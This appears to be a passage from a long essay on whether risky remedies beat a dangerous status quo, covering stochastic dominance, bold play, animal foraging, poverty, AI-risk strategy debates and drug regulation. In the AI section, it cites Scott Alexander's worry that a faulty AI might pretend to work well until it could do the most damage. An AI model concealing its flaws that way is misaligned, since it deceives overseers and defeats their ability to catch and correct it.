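A third, more surprising result is that if people are uncertain enough about how things will turn out, for reasons unrelated to their choice, almost any attitude to risk can commit them to the gamble with the higher expected value.

The result uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) illustrates this with two tickets on a coin toss. One pays $1 for heads, and the other pays $2 for tails. The second ticket turns out worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates the first because it offers the same chance of a bigger prize. Hardly any decision theorists defend choosing a dominated option. When only survival matters, there are just two levels of value, so the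 option with the better chance of survival dominates the other.

Most gambles don't dominate the safe choice by themselves. Tarsney's example is an action with a 50 percent chance of saving two lives and a 50 percent chance of causing one death. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing, but doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding any loss.

We may also be very uncertain, for unrelated reasons, about how much value the rest of the world contains, measured in lives. For any given total, such as 1,000, the gamble brings the world up to that total if it saves two lives and the rest of the world falls short by no more than two. It reduces the world's total to below 1,000 if it causes a death and the rest of the world exceeds 1,000 by less than one. If totals near 1,000 are about equally likely, the rest of the world is roughly twice as likely to be in the range where the gamble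 helps, because that range is twice as wide. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching 1,000. If the same is true of every other total, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and even a very cautious person should take it.

This works only under certain conditions:

- The background uncertainty must be independent of the choice and of how the gamble turns out.
- The value at stake in the gamble must simply add to the background value.
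- Extreme background values must not become unlikely too quickly. An exponential decline is slow enough, but the faster decline of a normal distribution is not.
- The background must be spread widely compared with the stakes.

The spread doesn't have to be enormous. Tarsney considers a person who is 95 percent sure that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. She can take an action that has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two people. The action has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is more than 25 percent. With this much background uncertainty, it dominates doing nothing once that chance is above about 25.2 percent.

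The requirement is much stricter when the benefit is large but unlikely. If the action might save 2,000 people instead of two, expected value favors it at a 0.025 percent chance of success, but dominance requires about 0.3 percent. Tarsney considers this an advantage because it lets people turn down tiny chances of astronomical rewards without ignoring expected value in ordinary cases.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, work out the exact condition under which accepting a gamble with money is dominant. They measure the gamble's riskiness, *R*, by how cautious a person would have to be to turn it down. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, *R* is about $110. They measure the background risk by a number, *S*, which is large when that risk's probability density rises slowly from the worst losses upwards. The condition is that *R*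 is no greater than *S*.

For two common bell-shaped distributions with exponential tails, the $11 gamble becomes dominant once the standard deviation of a person's wealth reaches $156 for one and $200 for the other. An even chance of winning $550 or losing $500 becomes dominant at about $8,000 to $10,000. An investor with $100,000 in an American stock index fund has a yearly standard deviation of around $15,000. Yet Mu and colleagues cite a study in which 71 percent of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down a hypothetical gamble on those same terms. They conclude that people who reject such bets and always prefer more money to less must be judging each bet in isolation, which economists call narrow framing.

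The condition about extreme values explains why this doesn't contradict risk vulnerability. The woman with an even chance of gaining or losing $80,000 will have at least $20,000. If she also takes the smaller gamble, she might have only $10,000. Her worst outcome is then worse, so taking the smaller gamble doesn't dominate refusing it. A person who followed maximin would refuse any gamble for this reason. Mu and colleagues avoid the problem for people with limited liability, whose losses stop at some floor, such as bankruptcy. The dominance result then holds even for a normal distribution, though it needs more background risk. If the woman has an average wealth of $100,000 and can't fall below zero, dominance for the $11 gamble requires background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,300.

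This argument can justify a risky remedy for a threat to humanity only if the stakes are small compared with some other, independent uncertainty. For someone who cares only about humanity, most of the uncertainty is about the catastrophe itself, so there is little independent uncertainty. Tarsney is considering people who care about the total value of everything that exists. Their background uncertainty is immense, because nobody knows how large the universe is, how many inhabited planets it has or whether the lives on them are good. He accepts that it seems odd at first for distant galaxies to affect what anyone should do, but they do so only by making it harder for a cautious person to find a reason to refuse the gamble. They don't make the gamble better or worse in any particular case.

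### Does caution favor the status quo?

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives an argument that a risk-averse person would choose neither the status quo nor the remedy. He directs it at longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future for humanity should be our top priority. He models four futures and values each by the happiness and suffering in it.

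| Future | Value, in years of very happy life | Current probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 100 billion | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10,000 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10 billion billion | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can leave things as they are or give to one of two imaginary charities. One reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other increases it by the same amount, by painless means. The probabilities of the remaining futures change in proportion. Giving to the first charity clearly has the highest expected value. It adds about a billion expected years of very happy life, because a long happy future is a hundred times more likely than a long miserable one.

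Pettigrew then uses a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak instead of expected value, which lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. The rule replaces the probability *p* of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller number, such as *p* to the power 1.5. Someone with that degree of caution values an even chance of 100 units at about 35 units for certain, which is fairly cautious but not bizarre.

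Under this rule, the weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The weight on the long miserable future rises slightly, to about 1 in 7 million. The worst future counts almost five times as much as the best, so a charity that makes both a little more likely does more harm than good. The rule ranks hastening extinction first, the status quo second and preventing extinction last. Pettigrew finds that hastening extinction still beats preventing it whatever the initial probability of extinction.

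Pettigrew thinks the argument may apply even to donors who aren't cautious themselves. Suppose the leader of a roped group of eight climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and if she falls, she will take everyone with her. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who impose a risk of harm on others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them.

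He doesn't claim to have shown that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will conclude instead that something is wrong with the longtermist's values or with the assumption that only consequences matter, and he leaves that open. But the argument does show that being cautious doesn't always mean leaving things alone. A cautious person tries to avoid the worst outcome, and if the status quo could lead there, they may have reason to make a drastic change.

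The ranking depends on how valuable the long happy future is and how cautious the person is. If art, knowledge and other achievements made that future between two and three times as valuable, a person with the degree of caution described above would again prefer to prevent extinction. A slightly more cautious person would not, even if it were eight times as valuable. The ranking can also change if both charities spend part of their money on making the surviving futures better. In practice, people who fear a miserable future can try to improve it instead of preventing it.

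Tarsney's theorem suggests another reply. Buchak's rule never recommends a stochastically dominated option. Compared with hastening extinction, preventing it has about 100 times as much expected upside as downside in Pettigrew's model. With exponential background uncertainty, that ratio is enough for preventing extinction to dominate if the middle half of the possible background values spans about 6 billion billion happy years, which is less than the value of the long happy future. Buchak's rule would then favor preventing extinction, however cautious the donor was.

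Uncertainty about human history can't be that large. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and even if each had lived for a century, they would have lived only 10 trillion years in total. The uncertainty would have to come from life elsewhere in the universe. So this reply may work for donors who count all of that life, but donors who count only human beings, as Pettigrew's basic model does, will need one of the other replies.

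### Which background risk is it?

The patient deciding about an operation may face several of these risks at once, and they affect her decisions in different ways. A heart condition that could kill her whatever she decides is a background risk to survival. It doesn't change how dangerous an operation she should accept for her own sake, but if she has no heirs, it gives her a reason to pay more for a safer surgeon. The chance of losing her job is a background risk to wealth, and it will probably make her more careful about risking her savings on an expensive treatment.

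Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty is more useful to someone who makes many small decisions for others, such as the head of a large charity. The good or harm from any one grant is tiny compared with everything else that might happen to the people the charity aims to help, so the risk of failure is little reason to turn down a grant with a high expected value.

The disease the operation would cure is not a background risk in any of these senses, because her choice changes that risk. She still needs the survival test for it.

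## Should someone who is losing take bigger gambles?

Suppose a woman must have $1,000 by tomorrow. One job pays $900, and another pays either $500 or $1,300 with equal chance. Both pay $900 on average, so a cautious person would normally take the first. But she should take the second, because it gives her a 50 percent chance of reaching $1,000 and the first gives her none. If she needed only $800, she should take the first job, because it would be certain to pay enough.

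People who expect a disaster sometimes reason the same way, and conclude that they should try something drastic because the normal course of events won't save them. This reasoning works if reaching the target is all that matters and the safe option really does fall short.

### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who owes money to the mafia. As Shepp (2009) retells the problem, the mafia will kill her unless she repays the whole debt, and all she can do is bet at a casino where the odds are against her. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives her a better chance than "bold play", which means betting everything she has each time, or just enough to clear the debt if that is less.

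Suppose a gambler has 2 units and owes 10, and a winning bet pays as much as she staked. She bets 2, and if she wins, she bets all 4. If she wins again, she has 8 and bets only the 2 she still needs. If she loses that bet, she has 6 and bets 4. If she loses again, she is back to 2.

Let *p* be the chance of winning each bet, and let *Q*(*x*) be her chance of reaching 10 when she has *x* units. Then

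*Q*(2) = *pQ*(4)

*Q*(4) = *pQ*(8)

*Q*(8) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*Q*(6)

*Q*(6) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*Q*(2).

Substituting each line into the one above it gives

*Q*(2) = *p*³(2 − *p*) / (1 − *p*²(1 − *p*)²).

A gambler who has 2 units, needs 10, and has a 45 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 15 percent chance of reaching 10 by betting boldly, which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach 10 if that is less. If the gambler bets 1 unit at a time, the chance is (*k*² − 1) / (*k*¹⁰ − 1), or about 8 percent, where *k* is (1 − *p*)/*p* and *p* is the chance of winning each bet.

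| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play reaches 10 | Unit bets reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 45% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 26% | 38% |

If the gambler has a 45 percent chance of winning each bet, she loses on average a tenth of every unit she stakes. A timid gambler stakes about 12 units in total before the game ends and a bold one only about 5, so the bold gambler loses less on average. At 55 percent, she gains on average a tenth of every unit she stakes, so it is better to stake more in total, and to do it in small bets so that a run of bad luck is less likely to ruin her. In a fair game she neither gains nor loses on average, so every strategy that continues until she has 0 or 10 units gives her the same 20 percent chance of reaching 10.

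The gambler starts with only a fifth of what she needs in every row of the table, so being behind is not enough reason to be bold. Bold play improves her chances when the drift is against her, meaning she loses more on average the longer she plays. It can also help when time is short. With only three bets at 55 percent, unit bets couldn't take her past 5, while bold play would reach 10 about 17 percent of the time.

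A patient who grows weaker each month is like the gambler at 45 percent, while one whose operation is quickly becoming safer is more like the gambler at 55 percent.

The strategies can have very different chances of success. *Bold Play*, a teaching page from Virtual Laboratories, points out that for given odds, the bold gambler's chance depends only on the ratio of her money to her target. If she has 20 units, needs 100 and has a 45 percent chance of winning each bet, she succeeds about 15 percent of the time. If she bet 1 unit at a time, she would succeed about once in 10 million attempts.

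According to Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, bold play is still best in an unfavorable even-money game when inflation keeps raising the target. When two players bet against each other, *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player is bold and the other is timid. But Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) show in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that bold play may not be optimal if the casino limits bet sizes.

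The gambler still loses money on average. With a 45 percent chance of winning each bet, bold play turns 2 units into an average of 1.5. She should play only because 2 units are worth nothing to her if the mafia kills her. If she could survive without paying the debt, she should keep her money.

### Hungry birds

Biologists have applied the same logic to animals. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a model of a small bird that has to build up enough reserves by nightfall to survive until morning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bird needs 100 units of energy and can feed at a steady site or a variable one. Its total by nightfall follows a bell curve with the same average at both sites, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 units at the steady site and 20 at the variable one.

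| Average total by nightfall | Survival at the steady site | Survival at the variable site |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

According to what biologists call the energy-budget rule, a bird should choose a feeding site with a variable food supply when it expects to fall short of the food it needs, and a site with a steady supply when it expects to have enough.

In one experiment that Kacelnik and Bateson describe, yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, chose between two feeding stations. One always gave four seeds, and the other gave either one or seven with equal chance. The birds preferred the variable station at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, and the constant one at 19°C. Varying the temperature was a good method because it changed the birds' needs but not the food. Earlier experiments had made birds wait longer after larger rewards, so nobody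 could tell whether they were reacting to the amounts or the delays.

Most of the evidence is less favorable. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies and found that animals were usually risk-averse when the amount of food varied, although in some studies their preference depended on their energy budget. When the delay before food varied instead, animals always preferred the variable option. Kacelnik and El Mouden later found the predicted switch in only 10 of the 35 studies they reviewed, according to *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023). They added that failures had become more common over time, even though journals probably prefer positive results. They also thought that researchers should never have expected the early experiments to work, because the experiments assumed that the animals already knew the probabilities.

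*On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) is more forgiving, arguing that the rule needs to hold only when an animal's expected reserves are close to the survival threshold. That is plausible, since a well-fed laboratory animal may never come near starvation. But it doesn't resolve a problem identified by Houston and Rosenström, which is that several species tend to leave a variable option after a bad result. The rule never predicts this, because a bird that has just had bad luck is further behind and so has at least as much reason to keep gambling.

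Houston and Rosenström explain that if the danger from predators and disease is the same whatever an animal does, it doesn't affect the best way to avoid starvation. The patient's heart condition cancelled out of the survival test for the same reason. However, the danger does matter if the animal can breed once it reaches a second, higher level of reserves. The animal may then do best to gamble for that level today, even if food is plentiful, because it may not live long enough to reach it slowly.

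### The desperation threshold

Some studies find that poor people avoid risk, and others find that they seek it. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, argue that both can be true. People have basic needs that they can't partly satisfy. For example, a tenant who pays 90 percent of her rent can still lose her home. If she has just enough for the rent, she should be very careful. If she is short, she may reasonably accept a gamble that loses money on average, because falling a little further short may not make her situation much worse. De Courson and colleagues call the dividing line the desperation threshold.

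*The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the same researcher, reviews laboratory tests. In one, 115 Canadian students picked imaginary apples and had to collect enough to "survive the week" and earn $2. They chose between two trees with the same average yield, one more variable than the other. The more likely they were to fail with the steadier tree, the more often they chose the variable one. Nearly all the other experiments have found the same pattern. In the experiments reported in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani and colleagues), players could steal points from one another, and they stole more when they had fewer points than they needed for a cash bonus.

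These experiments show that people can follow the logic when given an explicit target, but not that poor people live near such a target or that it governs their choices. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) investigated this using monthly surveys of 232 French and 240 British adults over a year. The surveys asked whether people would prefer a 50 percent chance of €800 or a sure payment, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. Anyone who accepted at least five of the seven gambles turned down a sure €500, which is more than the gamble's average payoff of €400.

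The researchers measured people's resources by comparing their income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy, and by asking how likely they thought they were to become destitute or lose their home or job.

| Group of survey answers | Accepted no gambles | Accepted at least five |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 6% |
| Lowest 5% by income and costs | 35% | 8% |
| Lowest 5% by people's own assessment | 24% | 12% |

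Extreme caution and extreme risk-taking were both more common among the poorest, although the increase from 6 to 8 percent could easily be due to chance. Even in the groups with the fewest resources, extreme caution was at least twice as common as extreme risk-taking.

The model also predicts a V-shape, in which willingness to gamble falls as people become poorer and then rises again below the threshold. De Courson and colleagues found this pattern when they used people's own assessment of their resources and fitted two straight lines to the data, but only about 4 percent of answers lay below the turning point. They did not find clear evidence of the V-shape when they used the measure based on income and costs, or when they fitted a smooth curve.

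People may be better than researchers at judging how close they are to financial ruin, because they know about their savings and future bills. But a person who is panicking for some other reason might exaggerate her money troubles and accept wild gambles. The gambles were also hypothetical, and the sample wasn't representative of either country.

Studies of real shocks can help show whether losses cause people to take more risks. One study described in the thesis compared homeowners who lost property in an unexpected Australian flood with neighbors whose houses stood just above the waterline. Those with losses took more risks in a gambling task, and the larger their losses, the more risks they took. Other disasters have made people more cautious. The model can explain either result, depending on how close people were to the threshold beforehand, so such studies can't easily refute it. Du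 Buisson de Courson acknowledges this and thinks that experiments and people's own assessments are stronger tests.

Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, in *Living on the Edge*, surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people with very low incomes in France. Most participants just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or antisocial acts such as stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship where people had no outside support. Many others could turn to family or public services, so their income alone made them look more desperate than they were.

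### When losing by less matters

People discussing AI risk online have borrowed a similar argument from American football. A team is down by 30 points with eight minutes left. It needs four touchdowns, and careful play will probably produce one, or two with luck. The opponents are happy to allow short passes because these use up time. The team should therefore throw long passes, even if 95 percent of them fail. It should also try trick plays, although these rarely work and other teams will be ready for them next time.

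Losing coaches seldom gamble that much. A coach whose long passes keep failing looks foolish and may lose by 30 points, while one who plays carefully might lose by only 14 and look respectable. Coaches therefore have an incentive to be too cautious, whereas a leader may gamble too much if other people bear the losses.

Some of this caution is sensible, though. In a regular-season game, a team in a hopeless position may do well to rest its best players and avoid injuries. The coach also has other goals, such as giving the fans a decent match and keeping his job. The argument's defender concedes that few situations have a single final target, and that even winning the Super Bowl, the championship game, might not be worth a young star's career.

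A losing team that values a narrow defeat even slightly more than a heavy one may have good reason not to gamble. Suppose a win is worth 100, a 14-point loss is worth 5, and a 30-point loss is worth 0. Careful play that always loses by 14 is worth 5, while aggressive play that wins 2 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 30 is worth only 2 on average. Aggressive play would have to win more than 5 percent of the time to be the better choice. A patient with a year to live has a similar reason to hesitate before a dangerous operation, because that year is worth something to her even if she can't be cured.

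The football argument's defender thinks AI is an exception, because if AI is likely to end the world in about ten years, other considerations hardly matter and people have to play to win. This is partly right, since nobody benefits from a narrower defeat if everyone dies. But a plan with a small chance of success may still be bad if it ruins a better chance.

### Plans that destroy the remaining chances

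Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, made this objection in the discussion of his "Death With Dignity" essay. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarises the essay as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival by aiming to die with dignity. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and taking their logarithm makes equal proportional changes in the odds count equally. A fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is then about as bad as a fall from 50 percent to 33 percent. Ladish finds talk of dying demotivating and prefers "play to your outs", a card player's phrase for playing for the cards that could still win the game.

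One participant asked about desperate strategies that people had previously rejected as too risky, adding that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky replied that he would prefer desperate strategies whose failure wouldn't destroy the futures that still had hope. The participant's suggestions included halting the supply of computer chips and using propaganda to coordinate people. He admitted that they were unlikely to succeed and were meant only to buy time. Yudkowsky thought it would be better to protect the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for an unexpected opportunity.

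Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival as things stand. A desperate plan has a 3 percent chance of saving everyone, but if it fails, the chance of survival falls to 5 percent. The total chance with the plan is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 8 percent, so the plan makes things worse. If failure did no damage, the same plan would raise the chance to nearly 13 percent.

Pessimism can make a harmful plan look attractive. Someone who thought humanity had only a 1 percent chance of survival would calculate that the plan raised it to about 3.5 percent. If the true chance were 10 percent, the plan would lower it.

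The casino and football analogies fail here. The gambler who owes money to the mafia has no chance unless she bets. A failed long pass usually uses up one attempt and some time, and the team can try again. But a failed plan to save humanity might discredit everyone working on a better one.

Another participant argued that people should break ethical rules for even a 1 in 100,000 improvement in humanity's odds. Someone replied that people can't judge such tiny changes reliably and often get the direction wrong. A different participant suspected that talk of unintended consequences was sometimes an excuse for keeping comfortable rules. That may be true, but a claimed benefit of 1 in 100,000 is so small that a slight chance of serious side effects would cancel it.

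Some participants also worried that people terrified of death would risk outcomes worse than death, such as lasting torture. The desperation threshold assumes that below a certain point things can't get much worse, but if they can, a person who expects to die still has a great deal to lose.

### Betting everything ten times

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued against extreme hostility to AI development by comparing it to the campaign against nuclear power. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were saving the world, but Aaronson argues that by making nuclear power slow and expensive to build, they increased reliance on fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. People who try to stop AI might be making a similar mistake. Accepting some risk might be better than refusing it, although a gamble that looks good once may still be a bad one to repeat.

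The essayist Scott Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks that most technologies have been very good bets. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to build AI and dies of something else a century or two later. But he doesn't think the good record of other technologies is enough to show that AI is a good bet, because their failures were limited and society recovered from them. A faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

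He compares this with a casino game in which a player with $1,000 has a 75 percent chance of winning each even-money bet. If she stakes everything five times in a row, she will end with about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76 percent chance of ending with nothing. Kelly betting, a rule from finance that aims at long-run growth, would have her stake half her money each time. If she won three bets and lost one, she would have about $1,690, whereas staking everything each time would have left her with nothing.

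Alexander concludes that people should take great bets on technology as long as they don't bet everything. If the world tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of turning out well, a few may cause terrible accidents, but most people will end up better off. If it tries ten technologies like AI with the same odds and everyone's life at stake, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

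Kelly betting and bold play call for opposite strategies because they suit different problems. The Kelly player has favorable odds, no deadline and no debt, so she has good reason to stay in the game. Under the Kelly rule, a gambler with a 45 percent chance of winning would not bet at all, so the rule doesn't help someone the mafia is about to kill over a debt.

The Kelly rule also assumes that the player can keep some money back, but nobody can stake only half of humanity's survival on a superintelligence. Applied strictly, the rule forbids any chance of losing everything, so it fails, like Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin, when every option carries that chance. Alexander applies it less strictly, accepting that every new technology, including the first vaccine, has had some tiny chance of destroying the world.

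Like Taleb and colleagues' argument about repeated risks, his calculation is weaker against a single gamble that would end the danger. If the status quo carried a 50 percent risk of extinction in each of ten periods, refusing to gamble would also leave a survival chance of 1 in 1,024, while a single gamble at even odds that brought permanent safety would leave a 50 percent chance. Anyone who makes that case for AI has to explain why the gamble would be the last. If every new generation of AI systems brought its own chance of disaster, humanity would still be gambling repeatedly with its survival.

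## How does medicine weigh untested treatments against deadly diseases?

Medicine has the longest record of choosing between a risky remedy and a dangerous status quo. A failed treatment harms a limited number of people, so doctors can count the deaths and change what they do. A grave prognosis has sometimes justified using an unproven drug, but it has also led doctors to harm patients they were trying to save.

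### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, which statisticians call a Type I error. It can also reject a drug that works, a Type II error. Either mistake can happen by chance, because patients on a useless drug sometimes do better than patients on a placebo, and patients on an effective drug sometimes don't.

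Regulators usually ask for results so strong that a useless drug would have only a 2.5 percent chance of producing them. Researchers typically enroll enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80 percent chance of passing. Under a stricter test, fewer useless drugs pass, but more effective drugs fail unless trials enroll more patients.

Officials may worry more about approving a bad drug than about rejecting a good one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that often criticizes the FDA, argues that they lean towards rejection because hardly anyone hears about the good drugs they turn down. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how lenient they should be.

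### Putting a price on each error

The false-approval rate is the chance that a useless drug passes the test. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the rate that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, the best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual rate is too lenient.

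In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) score the harm of each error per patient, from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. The score for rejecting an effective drug is the average severity of the disease, which they calculate from American figures on deaths and disability. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The score for approving a useless drug is 0.07, their estimate of the harm that medical treatment does when it goes wrong.

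Let *p* be the probability that the drug works, given the trial results. For pancreatic cancer, approval does less harm than rejection when 0.71*p* is more than 0.07(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 9 percent. For prostate cancer, *p* has to be above 58 percent. Doctors use the same kind of threshold to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have malaria.

The calculation also sets the size of the trial. A larger trial makes mistakes rarer, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and, if the drug works, delays it for everyone else.

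| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Suppose regulators tested 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones for pancreatic cancer, each in a trial of the size shown. If they accepted the usual 2.5 percent chance of approving a useless drug, they would approve two or three useless drugs and reject about 19 effective ones. If they accepted a 27.9 percent chance, they would approve 28 useless drugs but reject only one effective one. By the paper's estimates of the harm from each kind of mistake, the second set of mistakes does about a fifth as much harm as the first.

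The rates depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that, before the trial starts, a new drug has a 50 percent chance of being effective. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that a 60 percent chance would raise the best rate for pancreatic cancer to 51.2 percent. They don't report results for lower chances, but their formulas give a best rate of about 9 percent if a quarter of such drugs work, and about 4 percent if one in ten does. So if most new drugs for a deadly disease fail, the usual threshold may be close to right.

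The other assumption is that an effective drug would remove the whole burden of a disease, so rejecting it does as much harm as the disease itself. But most new cancer drugs are not cures, and the trials in the model are designed to detect quite a small effect. If an effective drug removed only a fifth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best rate would fall to about 6 percent. As in the survival test, the case for a risky remedy depends on how much of the danger it can remove.

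The model's exact numbers are less certain than its general conclusion that a regulator who applies one threshold to every disease will be too strict about some and too lenient about others. But even for pancreatic cancer, the best policy in the model includes a trial with over 2,000 patients.

The FDA has become more open to Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with an earlier estimate of how likely a drug is to work. In 2026 it issued draft guidance on using them in trials. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* calls the guidance a landmark but says it gives too little advice on choosing doses.

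### Ebola drugs before any human trial

In August 2014, West Africa was in the middle of the largest Ebola outbreak on record, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people. There was no proven treatment. A few drugs had worked in animals, but nobody had properly tested them in humans. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked a panel of 12 advisers whether doctors could use them anyway.

The panel met for three hours by conference call and agreed unanimously that they could. According to WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014), the members knew they were departing from the established system for regulating medicines. They attached several conditions:

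- The drug must have worked safely in animals, particularly in monkeys or other primates.
- Patients must know how uncertain its effects are and be free to refuse it.
- Clinics must be able to provide ordinary supportive care and deal with side effects.
- Doctors must collect the results and share them quickly.
- Emergency use must not delay proper trials or take resources away from controlling the outbreak.

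The panel also said that researchers had a moral duty to run the best trials they could during the outbreak, because there were too few cases to run them at other times. So it let doctors use the drugs before the usual evidence existed, as long as they then collected that evidence.

The panel's decision to extend its approval to people at high risk is harder to defend. It discussed sick patients together with healthy people who had been or might be exposed to the virus, but the acceptable added risk is very different for these groups. Suppose a drug prevents a third of Ebola deaths. By the survival test, a patient with a 60 percent chance of dying could accept an added risk of up to 33 percent. A healthy person with a 5 percent chance of catching the disease and dying of it could accept less than 2 percent.

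### What the PALM trial found

The next large Ebola outbreak began in August 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* reports that doctors there at first offered four experimental drugs under emergency rules, without a comparison group. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* says the organizers meant this as a temporary measure until a trial could begin. The trial started four months after officials declared the outbreak.

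*A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*, by Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues, reports that the PALM trial randomly assigned 681 patients to one of four drugs, in addition to standard care. ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, served as the comparison because an earlier trial had suggested that it helped, though the evidence narrowly fell short of proof. Every patient received an experimental drug, so nobody had to accept a placebo while facing a deadly disease.

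The table shows death rates after 28 days. The figures by viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) come from NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019).

| Drug | Deaths among all patients | Death rate, low viral load | Death rate, high viral load |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 84 of 169 (50%) | 25% | 85% |
| Remdesivir | 93 of 175 (53%) | 29% | 86% |
| mAb114 | 61 of 174 (35%) | 10% | 70% |
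| REGN-EB3 | 52 of 155 (34%) | 11% | 64% |

The trial added REGN-EB3 late, so the fair comparison is with the ZMapp patients who enrolled from then on, 51 percent of whom died. In August 2019, the trial's safety board recommended giving new patients only mAb114 or REGN-EB3.

Before the trial, all four drugs had looked promising enough to offer to dying patients, but two turned out to be much better than the others. If the patients who received ZMapp or remdesivir had died at the same rate as those who received the better drugs, about 60 fewer would have died. The researchers linked only four serious adverse events to the drugs, so side effects explain very little of this difference. The main danger of an untested drug in this case was that patients received it instead of a better one.

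Without a trial, doctors could easily have misjudged ZMapp. About 67 percent of people with Ebola died across the whole outbreak, so a doctor who saw 50 percent of patients die on ZMapp might have concluded that it was saving lives. But those patients had reached a treatment center and were getting good supportive care, which helps people survive with or without a drug. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, which combines the randomized trials, concludes that mAb114 and REGN-EB3 are better than standard care alone but that it is very uncertain whether ZMapp is.

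The better drugs also helped the sickest patients, unlike the implanted defibrillators, which seemed to do little for people with the weakest hearts. Among patients with a high viral load, about 15 percent survived on ZMapp, compared with 30 to 36 percent on the better drugs. Most still died even on the better drugs, which is a reason to keep looking for more effective treatments.

### Heart drugs that caused the deaths they were meant to prevent

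A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so they expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses this expectation as a standard example of plausible biological reasoning that went wrong. The FDA approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1984 for a dangerous form of rapid heartbeat, according to *Flecainide How and When*.

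The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. Researchers gave one of the two drugs to 755 heart attack survivors and a placebo to another 743. They stopped after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this, since even the low end of the estimated range was a 60 percent increase in deaths.

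Individual doctors were unlikely to notice this. Flecainide was supposed to prevent sudden death, so if a patient taking it died suddenly, her doctor would naturally blame the disease. When a remedy can cause the same harm it is meant to prevent, people may need a comparison group to see that it has done any harm.

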